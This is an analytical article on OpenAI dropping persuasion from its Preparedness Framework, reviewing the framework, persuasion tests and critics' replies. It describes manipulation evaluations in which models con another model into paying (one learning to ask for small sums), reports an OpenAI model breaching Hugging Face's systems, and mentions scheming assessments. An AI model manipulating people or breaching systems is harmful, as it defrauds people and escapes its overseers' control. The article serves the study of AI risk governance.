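# Moving a risk category out of a frontier AI safety framework: OpenAI's persuasion decision and comparable cases

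## Safety frameworks, usage policies and model behavior rules

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, which names the gravest dangers of its models and sets conditions for releasing them. OpenAI had defined persuasion as models convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) left persuasion to the company's model behavior rules, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Was this a sensible limit on the framework's scope, or did it remove a safeguard?

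Since 2023, developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published documents usually called safety frameworks. A safety framework lists certain severe risks, sets the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous in each, and states what the developer must do when a model reaches that level. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but legislation now overlaps with them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with a California law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

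### From a named risk to a published result

A safety framework makes permission to release a model depend on a measurement of what the model can do. Cybersecurity is the easiest category to trace through this process, because in 2026 a model reached OpenAI's highest threshold for it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has three Tracked Categories, which the company must measure for each covered model: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research). To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

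For each category, OpenAI then writes a threat model that describes how the ability could lead to harm on that scale. In cybersecurity, the worry is that a model could remove certain bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks criminals can mount, which would tip the balance toward the attackers. The company uses the threat model to set capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

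Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could extract, and treats the result as a lower bound. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower tests, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The group considers the scores, but they do not determine its finding.

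Under the release condition, OpenAI may not deploy a model that has crossed the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI has also promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group if necessary. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying, redacted where it thinks necessary. Much of this appears in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model.

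On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released Astra with a system card two days later. The Critical finding comes first in the list of things to know in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

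The framework can therefore delay a product, but how strictly it does so depends on OpenAI, which writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. The stop in Astra's case was partial. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after another of its models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, then went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still in progress on August 18. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman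 called the structure of version 2 more sensible than its predecessor's, but objected that OpenAI had set no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

### Three lighter tracks

A developer that removes a risk from its safety framework can still cover it under other policies. OpenAI named three such policies for persuasion.

Model behavior rules describe how a model should respond, and the developer trains the model to follow them and checks the result. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, first issued in 2024. Some are fixed, so neither a business building on the model nor an individual user can switch them off, while others are defaults that either may change. In the October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI pledged not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. This is more a promise about OpenAI's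 own conduct than an instruction a model could follow. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI places its red-line principles, which include this pledge, among commitments that go beyond directly measurable model behavior.

Model behavior rules are also limited when harm comes from many small acts. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's intent or how its answer will be used. Someone running a network of fake accounts could ask for a thousand short posts about a local election in separate requests, each of which might look like ordinary copywriting.

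Usage policies set rules for customers. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. It bars customers from using the company's services to manipulate or deceive people, and from political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Customers who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal. OpenAI may also grant particular partners exceptions to some restrictions, case by case. Enforcement comes mainly after release, although OpenAI used to do some checks earlier. According to its changelog, which goes back to 2021, developers had to wait for approval of their applications until October 2022. In November 2022 the company stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. Even the old review assessed what a customer wanted to build rather than how capable the model was.

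Misuse monitoring and investigation work at the level of the account. OpenAI's platform safety teams track how people use the products, take enforcement action and pass what they learn to the teams that work on earlier stages. They can detect patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as a thousand election posts, but only once someone has begun producing them. OpenAI publishes some of its findings. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), it pointed to four reports from the previous year, two of them on covert influence operations.

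All three tracks already applied to persuasion when OpenAI moved the category. In that same February document, OpenAI still evaluated persuasion under the framework and could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Its measures to reduce the risk included refusals, usage policies, monitoring and enforcement. The move two months later therefore added no new protection through these policies, and it removed the framework's evaluation and its condition for deployment.

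OpenAI still uses the same tools within the framework for the categories that remain. It may argue that a model with High capability in cybersecurity is safe to release because its monitors will catch attackers in time, but it must then assess whether they do, for instance by timing how quickly it closes a known loophole or counting the accounts a tester can open undetected. For a risk category outside the framework, OpenAI can continue the same monitoring without any duty to show that it is enough.

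### Five functions

The table compares the four tracks on the five functions that matter most here, to show what a risk gains or loses when it is moved from one to another. The comparison is based on OpenAI's own documents, and actual practice may be better or worse.

| Function | Preparedness Framework | Model Spec | Usage policies | Misuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring ability before release | Yes, for each Tracked Category | No; tests cover compliance with the rules | No | No; it starts with use |
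| Release condition | Yes, from the High threshold up | None stated | None for the model; conditions for customers | None |
| Named decision-maker | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and board oversight | A broad group of staff from several departments | None named | Platform safety teams, for enforcement |
| Public report | Test results and reasons, for major releases | The text, plus compliance results | The text | Reports on selected cases |
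| Procedure for changing the rule | Advisory group reviews, leadership decides; review at least once a year | Open to proposals from all staff; public versions | Dated changelog; no approval steps stated | None stated |

The first row does not show the difference between testing a model's conduct and testing its abilities. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, with scores charted by section. Because those tests measure conduct, a model could pass all of them and still be far more persuasive than its predecessor without the scores showing it. The framework's tests measure ability, so OpenAI removes most refusals, which could otherwise hide what a model can do.

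The Model Spec, as OpenAI uses it, is also poorly suited to deciding whether a model can be released. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. A rule that every released model breaks to some degree can guide training, but it can be a strict condition of release only if someone decides how much failure is acceptable.

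The tracks also differ in how visibly OpenAI changes them. It recorded the persuasion decision in the framework's change log and briefly explained it in the body, so critics could find it and respond. OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post about each update to the Model Spec, though anyone can follow the versions on a public site. The October 2025 entry in the usage policies' changelog is a single sentence about a "universal set of policies" across products, so readers have to compare the old and new texts to see what changed.

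### Scoping and abandonment

Scoping means limiting a safety framework to the risks its method suits and leaving the rest to more suitable policies. There is a good case for this, because the method is expensive and requires a measurable ability and a harm that safeguards can limit. For other risks, it produces a score that nobody knows how to act on. OpenAI argues from priorities. It says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised "a sharper focus" on the risks that matter most. When the danger comes from what organized groups do with fairly ordinary text, an investigator with account data may well learn more than an evaluator could by testing the model before release.

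Abandonment means that the developer still says it is addressing, studying and monitoring the risk, but it no longer has to measure the ability, no result can delay a release, and no particular person is responsible for the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, interpreted OpenAI's move in roughly this way in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He granted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society at large, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI, because such a framework is meant to track risks "long before they become problems."

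The two readings differ on whether a developer can safely wait until after release to learn how much harm a model's persuasion does. If persuasive models cause harm slowly and people can repair it, monitoring will give warning in time and testing before release adds little. But a warning from account data would come too late if one model could be much more persuasive than the last and could sway something hard to redo, such as an election.

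The document that covers a risk does not determine how strictly the developer controls it. A developer could attach an ability test and a release rule to its model behavior rules, so a risk could leave the safety framework and keep most of its safeguards. A risk can also lose many safeguards while staying in the framework. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a lighter status called a Research Category, under which it must keep developing threat models and tests but sets no thresholds. Persuasion did not get this status, although OpenAI says it continues to study its models' persuasive abilities. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, which covers part of the same subject.

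Document and category names can also mislead outsiders in a simpler way. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* listed "harmful persuasion" among the areas of the Preparedness Framework and included a statement that models must undergo safety evaluations before deployment. Anyone relying on that article would have concluded that OpenAI had to test Astra for persuasion before releasing it, a requirement the company had ended nearly sixteen months earlier.

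## Persuasion as a tracked risk at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI first required its models to be tested for persuasion on December 18, 2023, in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework then had four Tracked Categories: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Between August 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published Medium persuasion ratings for GPT-4o, the o1 models, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model.

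### Four levels and two ceilings

In the beta framework, OpenAI (2023) applied the persuasion category to both fixed texts and conversations that a model generates. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a great deal of human work, and OpenAI gave the examples of a one-to-one grassroots conversation and a highly polished podcast. OpenAI worried that a model could produce any persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost, so it graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could produce this way.

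| Level | The model's content is about as persuasive as | OpenAI's reason for the level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact | Release and development may go on |
| Medium | "Typical human-written content", such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly assigned person | A significant aid to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams, like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce | Release and development may go on |
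| High | "A country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium |
| Critical | No human equivalent: it could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest | A superhuman threat, useful for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to High |

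The two ceilings applied to the score after safeguards. OpenAI committed to running the same tests on each model without safety measures ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"). A model that scored High before mitigation could still be deployed if refusals, or a restriction to trusted customers, brought the risk down to Medium. A score of High or above also required OpenAI to strengthen its security against theft of the model. These rules applied if a model reached the relevant level in any one category, or was forecast to reach it soon.

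OpenAI justified tracking persuasion alongside biological weapons by describing its four risk categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), so it covered a model's ability to con one person as well as to sway an electorate. OpenAI gave a sentence or two of reasoning for each risk level. It called all its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them as research came in.

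*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a largely welcoming review of the beta version, called the persuasion levels "far too vague" and gave the section an "incomplete." It asked how many people a model should be able to persuade, of what, and under what conditions. It found "country-wide change agent" an odd term and wanted a numerical scale. It also asked what happens when a model that writes as well as a typical op-ed can tailor its argument to each reader.

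The vagueness mattered most at the border between Medium and High, the only threshold at which the category could stop a release. The gap between an op-ed writer and a person who changes a whole country's politics is wide, and OpenAI gave no effect size, number of people or length of time that would place a model above or below the threshold.

The beta framework also had a procedure for changing its contents, which would cover dropping a category. A team proposing a change had to send the Safety Advisory Group a written case with the evidence for and against, and OpenAI's leadership would then decide. OpenAI committed to keeping these documents visible to its board and, with redactions, to its staff, but did not commit to publishing them.

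### Opinion studies with GPT-4o

OpenAI came closest to testing its own definition with GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, describes a study that measured participants' opinions on selected political topics after they read articles written by the model or talked to a chatbot running on it, and compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve instances. By thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, the text version "marginally" crossed from Low into Medium.

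That rating looks defensible, perhaps even cautious. Medium meant matching typical human writing, but OpenAI compared GPT-4o with professionals. If the two had been equally persuasive, each would have won about six of the twelve comparisons, so GPT-4o's three wins suggest it was somewhat less persuasive. OpenAI did not give effect sizes for the text study, so it is unclear how close the other nine were.

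For the larger voice study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters all rated the Senate race as safe. Participants heard an audio clip from the model or a human, or held a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences. The model's clips were 78 percent as effective as human clips, and its conversations were 65 percent as effective as human conversations. A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8 percent for the model's conversations and minus 0.72 percent for its clips. Both are close to zero, although OpenAI reported no margin of error. Participants then heard recordings that supported the opposing side, to undo any remaining influence. OpenAI rated the voice version Low.

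GPT-4o was rated Low in every other category, but OpenAI set a model's overall rating by its worst category, so persuasion alone made it a Medium-risk model. The rating did not affect the release, because OpenAI could sell Medium models and had already released the text version before it published the system card. An August 2024 forum post, read aloud on the podcast The Nonlinear Library, complained that OpenAI's High thresholds were "alarmingly high" and that its Medium ones "don't matter at all."

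### Arguments from Reddit

Starting with the o1 series, which reasons at length before answering, OpenAI used tests that it could repeat for each model instead of measuring whether people changed their minds. The main test used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

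OpenAI collected posts from the forum and persuasive replies that people had written, then prompted its models to answer the same posts. Human graders read a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these evaluations to calculate a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen model reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A result of 50 percent means the model and humans are equally persuasive, and OpenAI treated anything above 95 percent as clearly superhuman.

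The September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* covered two early versions, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The older GPT-3.5 scored 50.2 percent, o1-mini 69.5, GPT-4o 78.1 and o1-preview 81.8. OpenAI concluded that the new models wrote about as persuasively as humans but did not outperform top human writers, and so did not reach the High risk level.

In December, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a new edition for the finished model, placed o1, o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o all between 80 and 90 percent. It attributed small differences from the earlier results to newer versions of GPT-4o and o1-preview, but neither change explains why o1-mini had gained ten points or more on the same test in three months. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that much of the card did not test o1.

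A more basic weakness of the ChangeMyView scores is that the graders were not the people who held the opinions. The scores therefore measured how persuasive a reply looked to a third party, rather than whether it changed the poster's mind. The scale's low ceiling also limited how often a model could win outright. If one human reply in ten earned the top mark, a model that earned it every time would win outright only 90 percent of the time and tie the rest. OpenAI did not explain how it counted ties.

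Even a perfect score would have been hard to translate into the framework's levels. A model that beats nearly every commenter on a Reddit forum is not obviously a country-wide change agent. OpenAI called scores above 95 percent "superhuman," the beta framework's word for Critical, but did not state in either edition which level such a score would indicate.

In a separate test of political persuasion, people saw two short social media messages, written by different models from the same prompt and for the same side, and picked the more persuasive one. The prompts called for a range of strategies, including sarcasm, disparagement and optimizing for virality. Against GPT-4o, o1-preview won just under 54 percent of the time in September and o1-mini about 47 percent. In December, a version of o1 without safety training won 47.1 percent of the time against the newer GPT-4o. The version with safety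 training has no score because it refused to write the messages. The test included no human-written messages, so it could rank OpenAI's models against one another but could not place them on a scale defined by human persuasion.

### Two games between models

OpenAI's other two tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the mark. OpenAI tells the con artist to manipulate the other party into making a payment, and tells the mark that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations and measures how often the mark pays and what share of the possible $100,000 it gives away.

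In the game MakeMeSay, the manipulator receives a codeword, such as "exhausted" or "crate," and has to get GPT-4o to say it without raising suspicion. The manipulator may not say the word first. It loses if GPT-4o never says the word, or if GPT-4o guesses the word after being told about the game at the end. OpenAI ran 32 conversations per codeword. The game was attractive partly because it did not trigger the model's refusals, since asking a model to play a game is not against policy.

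| Test | o1, December 2024 | Deep research, February 2025 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | 80 to 90 percent | 80 to 90 percent | Not in the card |
| Political messages | Refused | Not in the card | Not in the card |
| MakeMePay, conversations with a payment | 27 percent | 36 percent | 57 percent |
| MakeMePay, share of the money | 4 percent | 21 percent | Less than deep research |
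| MakeMeSay, games won | About 20 percent better than GPT-4o (whole o1 series) | 24 percent, worse than GPT-4o | 72 percent |
| Level | Medium | Medium | Medium |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released at the end of January 2025, won 62 percent of its MakeMeSay games and also received a Medium rating.

The MakeMePay figures depend heavily on tactics. OpenAI (2025) examined GPT-4.5's conversations for that model's system card and found that it had learned to ask for only two or three dollars, which the target often paid. Deep research succeeded less often but collected about $58 per success, against roughly $15 for o1. Which model is the better manipulator depends on whether one is more worried about many small frauds or a few large ones, and OpenAI had not specified that in its risk levels. Both games also measure how easily GPT-4o is persuaded, and these system cards did not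 show that people are persuaded by the same things.

OpenAI also listed fewer persuasion tests as its models improved, with four for o1, three for deep research and two for GPT-4.5. It gave no reason for leaving ChangeMyView out of the GPT-4.5 card. The two remaining tests were the games, which OpenAI labeled "contextual." The *o3-mini System Card* had described a different kind of test, the "indicator," whose results OpenAI maps to risk levels. If contextual tests were not indicators, as the label suggests, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion without publishing any result that its method tied to a risk level.

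GPT-4.5 had the best scores OpenAI had published on both measures of success in the games, and OpenAI called its performance state-of-the-art. OpenAI rated it Medium, the same rating GPT-4o had received six months earlier for marginally crossing a threshold. The Medium band was very wide, and readers of the system cards could not tell whether GPT-4.5 was near the top of it.

### Deep research and the API

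Deep research is an OpenAI agent that searches the internet in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI first offered it in ChatGPT and not through its API, which lets developers build a model into their own products. OpenAI is said to have kept the model out of the API in February 2025 because it was still reconsidering how to deal with persuasion. If that is accurate, it would be the clearest case of the persuasion category affecting a release.

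In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion and judged it a poor tool for mass campaigns because it was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had low rate limits. Someone running such a campaign would probably choose something cheaper, faster and less verbose. OpenAI added that it was "actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion." The web edition of the card has the same wording and does not mention withholding the model from the API.

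That silence is weaker evidence than it would normally be because someone altered or rebuilt the web edition after its stated date. The page is dated February 25, 2025, but it contains a table of the three Tracked Categories from version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI did not publish until April.

The claim is plausible. Low rate limits apply to the product rather than the model itself, and a developer with API access could automate requests far more easily than a ChatGPT subscriber. A company that relied on those limits to rule out mass persuasion would have had reason to keep the model in ChatGPT. But OpenAI did not make that argument in the card, and it later opened the API to deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. Without a statement from OpenAI that persuasion was the reason, the episode cannot count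 as a release that OpenAI held back because of the category.

OpenAI offered deep research to its Pro subscribers first and published the persuasion results when it widened access. Shortly before that, it had promised in its February update on safety commitments to publish the system card before the expansion. *We're in Deep Research*, written in the interval, noted that the public knew only that the model had been rated Medium and had gone through OpenAI's internal committees. OpenAI's staff had applied the release condition, but the first customers could not see the results.

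### Effects of the Medium rating

On the published record, no persuasion score stopped or delayed an OpenAI model. The category required OpenAI to test for persuasion regularly and assign a level, and the system cards gave outsiders figures to compare. Publishing them was OpenAI's choice, because its beta framework had promised a scorecard but made the resulting reports available only to the company's board and staff.

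The Medium rating also seems to have prompted some safeguards, though the beta framework did not require OpenAI to add any at that level. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI listed heightened monitoring for persuasion and gave the rating as the reason. The same list included targeted investigations of influence operations and a new refusal behavior for political persuasion, which is consistent with o1's refusal to write political messages.

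There is little evidence that safety training made the models less persuasive. On ChangeMyView, o1-preview scored 81.8 percent with it and 75.7 percent without. On MakeMePay, o1 obtained payments in 27 percent of conversations with safety training, three points more than without, though it collected slightly less money. By the time of deep research, OpenAI had stopped plotting the version without safety training for these tests, saying that the model did not refuse the tasks anyway. If a model had reached High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that brought the risk back to Medium. Its refusals covered openly political requests but did not stop a scam or an argument about house guests' shoes (an example from the ChangeMyView forum on Reddit).

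OpenAI promised in its beta framework that independent third parties would audit its scorecard. The outside evaluators whose work OpenAI described in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 system cards, METR and Apollo Research, assessed autonomy and whether the models might scheme against their developers, but not persuasion.

By early 2025, OpenAI doubted that its tests captured the risk. In the o3-mini system card, it warned that its evaluations might miss the effects of talking to a model repeatedly over weeks or months. In the cards for deep research and GPT-4.5, it added that real-world persuasion risks involve how content is personalized, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. The influence operations it had caught on its platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. None of its published tests had covered these, apart from the one-week follow-up in the GPT-4o voice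 study, which measured how long an effect lasted rather than what repetition does.

This criticism of the tests was sound, but it meant that OpenAI was still promising not to release a model that scored above Medium while conceding that it could not yet assess the danger properly. OpenAI had already run a study with thousands of people, and it could have built a better test by extending that design to personalized messages over several weeks. Repeating that test for every model would have been slow and expensive, and OpenAI would still have had to decide what result amounted to a country-wide change agent. In April 2025, less than two months after the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI removed the category.

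## OpenAI's reasons for moving persuasion out, and the replies

OpenAI explained the removal in a paragraph of about 150 words and one entry in a change log. It wrote in the paragraph that its Model Spec prohibits using its products "to manipulate political views" and that it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities and investigating misuse. It added that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level," and ended by saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion." In the change log, it repeated these policies and also cited its ban on political campaigning and lobbying.

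OpenAI gave three reasons for the move: other policies already cover persuasion, society as a whole is better placed to deal with it, and it does not meet the framework's standard for severe harm. Only the third could justify the decision by itself, because OpenAI could give the other two for categories it kept. For example, it also monitors accounts for hacking, which is still in the framework. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development and to contribute to "improved public policy and pandemic preparedness", but OpenAI did not take the need for that wider effort as a reason to stop testing for biological weapons.

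### Other policies and society-wide remedies

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune the next day, quoted a range of reactions. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI governance at the policy institute RAND Europe, described the change without condemning it. He said persuasion might now become a matter for society and regulators, or OpenAI might fold it into its existing guidelines on developing and using models. OpenAI had claimed both, without specifying which parts of the old category would go where. Krishna added that the effect on politics remained to be seen.

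The policies OpenAI named are mostly about politics, but the old persuasion category was wider. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included scams, targeted phishing messages and the extraction of secrets in it. MakeMePay, one of the last two persuasion tests OpenAI was still publishing in February 2025, was a test of fraud. Misuse investigators can pursue scammers as well as propagandists, so fraud still had some coverage. But a ban on campaigning and a rule about political views do not address fraud, and OpenAI did not mention it in its explanation. OpenAI also described the political rule slightly more firmly in the change log, which refers to "policy prohibitions" on campaigning and lobbying, than in the announcement published the same day, which refers to "restricting" them.

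As examples of its work on society-wide remedies, OpenAI cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition that develops a standard for recording where media came from, and its support for bills in Florida and California on labeling AI content. Labels help against a faked video of a candidate, but they help much less when someone knows she is talking to a chatbot and changes her mind anyway. Such conversations were part of what the persuasion category measured.

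OpenAI's beta framework gave a model its highest risk level, Critical, if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that no society-wide response could hope to deal with such a model, even if people knew about it and tried to respond in advance. He thought the same probably applied at the High level, the "country-wide change agent." He accepted that other teams at OpenAI, and society, should handle the milder dangers of the Medium level.

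This criticism seems right, because media literacy and content labels help people resist ordinary persuasion, and OpenAI had defined Critical as the point where almost nobody can resist. OpenAI could still have replied that no model will ever reach that level, or that none will for many years. It did not make that argument, although plausibility is one of its five criteria.

### The severe-harm definition and the five criteria

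OpenAI hardly changed its definition of severe harm, so the definition does little to explain why it moved persuasion out. In 2023 it counted a risk as catastrophic if it could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or "the severe harm or death of many individuals." Version 2 keeps the economic figure and changes the human one to "the death or grave injury of thousands of people," which puts a number on "many" without clearly raising the threshold.

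The framework's purpose had not changed either. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the framework was there "to focus on catastrophic risks" and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI." But the beta version had the same focus and still included persuasion. The first of the two worked examples at the end of that document is about persuasion. In that example, a newly trained model scores High, and the company holds back its release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium. The company also tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups cannot steal the model.

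The five criteria were new in April 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that it had drawn them partly from a framework published by Meta. The table compares each criterion with what OpenAI had written about persuasion in the beta version.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What OpenAI wrote about persuasion in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm | A Critical model would be a powerful weapon for "controlling nation-states" |
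| Measurable | Tests of abilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm | Eight sketched tests with humans as targets, but thresholds it called speculative |
| Severe | A plausible threat model, somewhere in the area, that would create severe harm | Effects on elections and democracy, with no estimate of deaths or costs |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with the tools of about 2021 at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost | Models could make persuasive content "nearly zero-cost to generate" |
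| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would repair it | Nothing on either point |

OpenAI never said which criterion persuasion fails. Its final sentence on the subject mentions "a specific definition of severe harms," with a footnote to the figures, and then "the criteria for inclusion." This could mean that the harms from persuasion are not severe enough, or that persuasion fails one or more of the other criteria.

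By OpenAI's own earlier account, persuasion should meet at least one of these criteria, that the risk be net new. The beta framework included persuasion because OpenAI worried that models would make strong persuasion almost free, and version 2 counts an outcome as net new if nobody could previously have achieved it "for that cost."

Whether persuasion meets the severity criterion is harder to judge. OpenAI had justified its persuasion levels by their effects on elections and on the control of states, and it is unclear how to convert a stolen election into deaths or dollars. But the criterion is easy to meet as written, since one plausible threat model in the area is enough. To exclude persuasion on this ground, OpenAI would have to hold that even a model able to control nation-states could not plausibly cause harm on the required scale, or that its description of the Critical level had been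 unrealistic.

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, objected to the scale of harm the framework requires. She told Fortune that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals like children or people with little understanding of AI, and to people living under authoritarian governments. That is a good reason for OpenAI to have strong protections for children, but a weaker argument about this framework, which OpenAI designed for harms in the thousands of lives, leaving smaller ones to other policies. Such cases could meet the framework's criteria only if they added up to thousands of grave injuries, and even then OpenAI could reply that harm that builds up person by person leaves time for a remedy.

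Mowshowitz guessed that OpenAI had this last criterion, instantaneous or irremediable, in mind, because he could find no other technical explanation. He had attacked the requirement when Meta first proposed it. This time he conceded that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out of the framework. But he objected that persuasion may prevent its own remedy, because people whom a model has convinced will not want to undo the result, and a model at the Critical level could presumably convince its users that it was not.

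The objection applies strongly to any remedy that depends on the persuaded people noticing and complaining. It applies less to OpenAI's misuse investigators, who look at account data and need not talk to the model. They could still spot a network of accounts that was persuading thousands of people, but they would have more trouble with a model that persuaded people during ordinary use, where no account is breaking a rule.

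An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, quoted anonymously by Fortune, gave what may be the best defense of the move. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service because the risk is difficult to evaluate before release. He also called the risk more "amorphous and ambivalent" than that of a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

OpenAI's record supports his point that persuasion is hard to measure. Its Reddit scores and its games between models never showed how close a model was to the High level. Persuasion can do good as well as harm, but that does less to distinguish it from the categories OpenAI still tracks. Goldman and Kahn cited researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI likewise introduces its biology and cybersecurity categories as abilities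 that help scientists and defenders as well as attackers, and it tracks them anyway.

### What else might have changed

Two explanations fit the documents better than the idea that OpenAI changed its view of severe harm. The first is that OpenAI had never checked its original list of risks against its definition of severe harm. In 2023 it grouped risks partly for operational convenience. Once it wrote down explicit criteria, persuasion was the category with the least obvious route to mass casualties. If so, the removal corrected an old inconsistency, which OpenAI could have explained in a sentence.

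The second possible reason is that persuasion is slow to test. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as one reason for revising the framework and wanted automated evaluations that could keep up. An opinion study with thousands of participants cannot run every few weeks. This would be an understandable reason, but OpenAI did not connect it to persuasion, and version 2 still allows slow studies in biology, such as laboratory work by outside evaluators.

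OpenAI may well have a fuller answer that it hasn't published. If it followed the beta framework's procedure for changes, someone wrote a document giving the grounds for dropping persuasion and the best objections to doing so. Publishing that document, with redactions, would settle most of these questions. Future changes may be less well documented, because version 2 no longer requires a proposal to present the evidence on both sides.

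OpenAI was more specific about AI self-improvement, which it split off from the older model autonomy category and made a Tracked Category in the same revision. It called the risk "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable," naming three of the five criteria. The harms it expected from self-improvement are indirect and, in its words, "hard-to-predict," so an uncertain path to mass harm cannot by itself have disqualified persuasion.

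### The lighter status OpenAI did not use

Version 2 includes Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria for tracking but "nonetheless have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm." Besides working on threat models and tests for these capabilities, OpenAI promises to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies a change. OpenAI listed five Research Categories and did not include persuasion.

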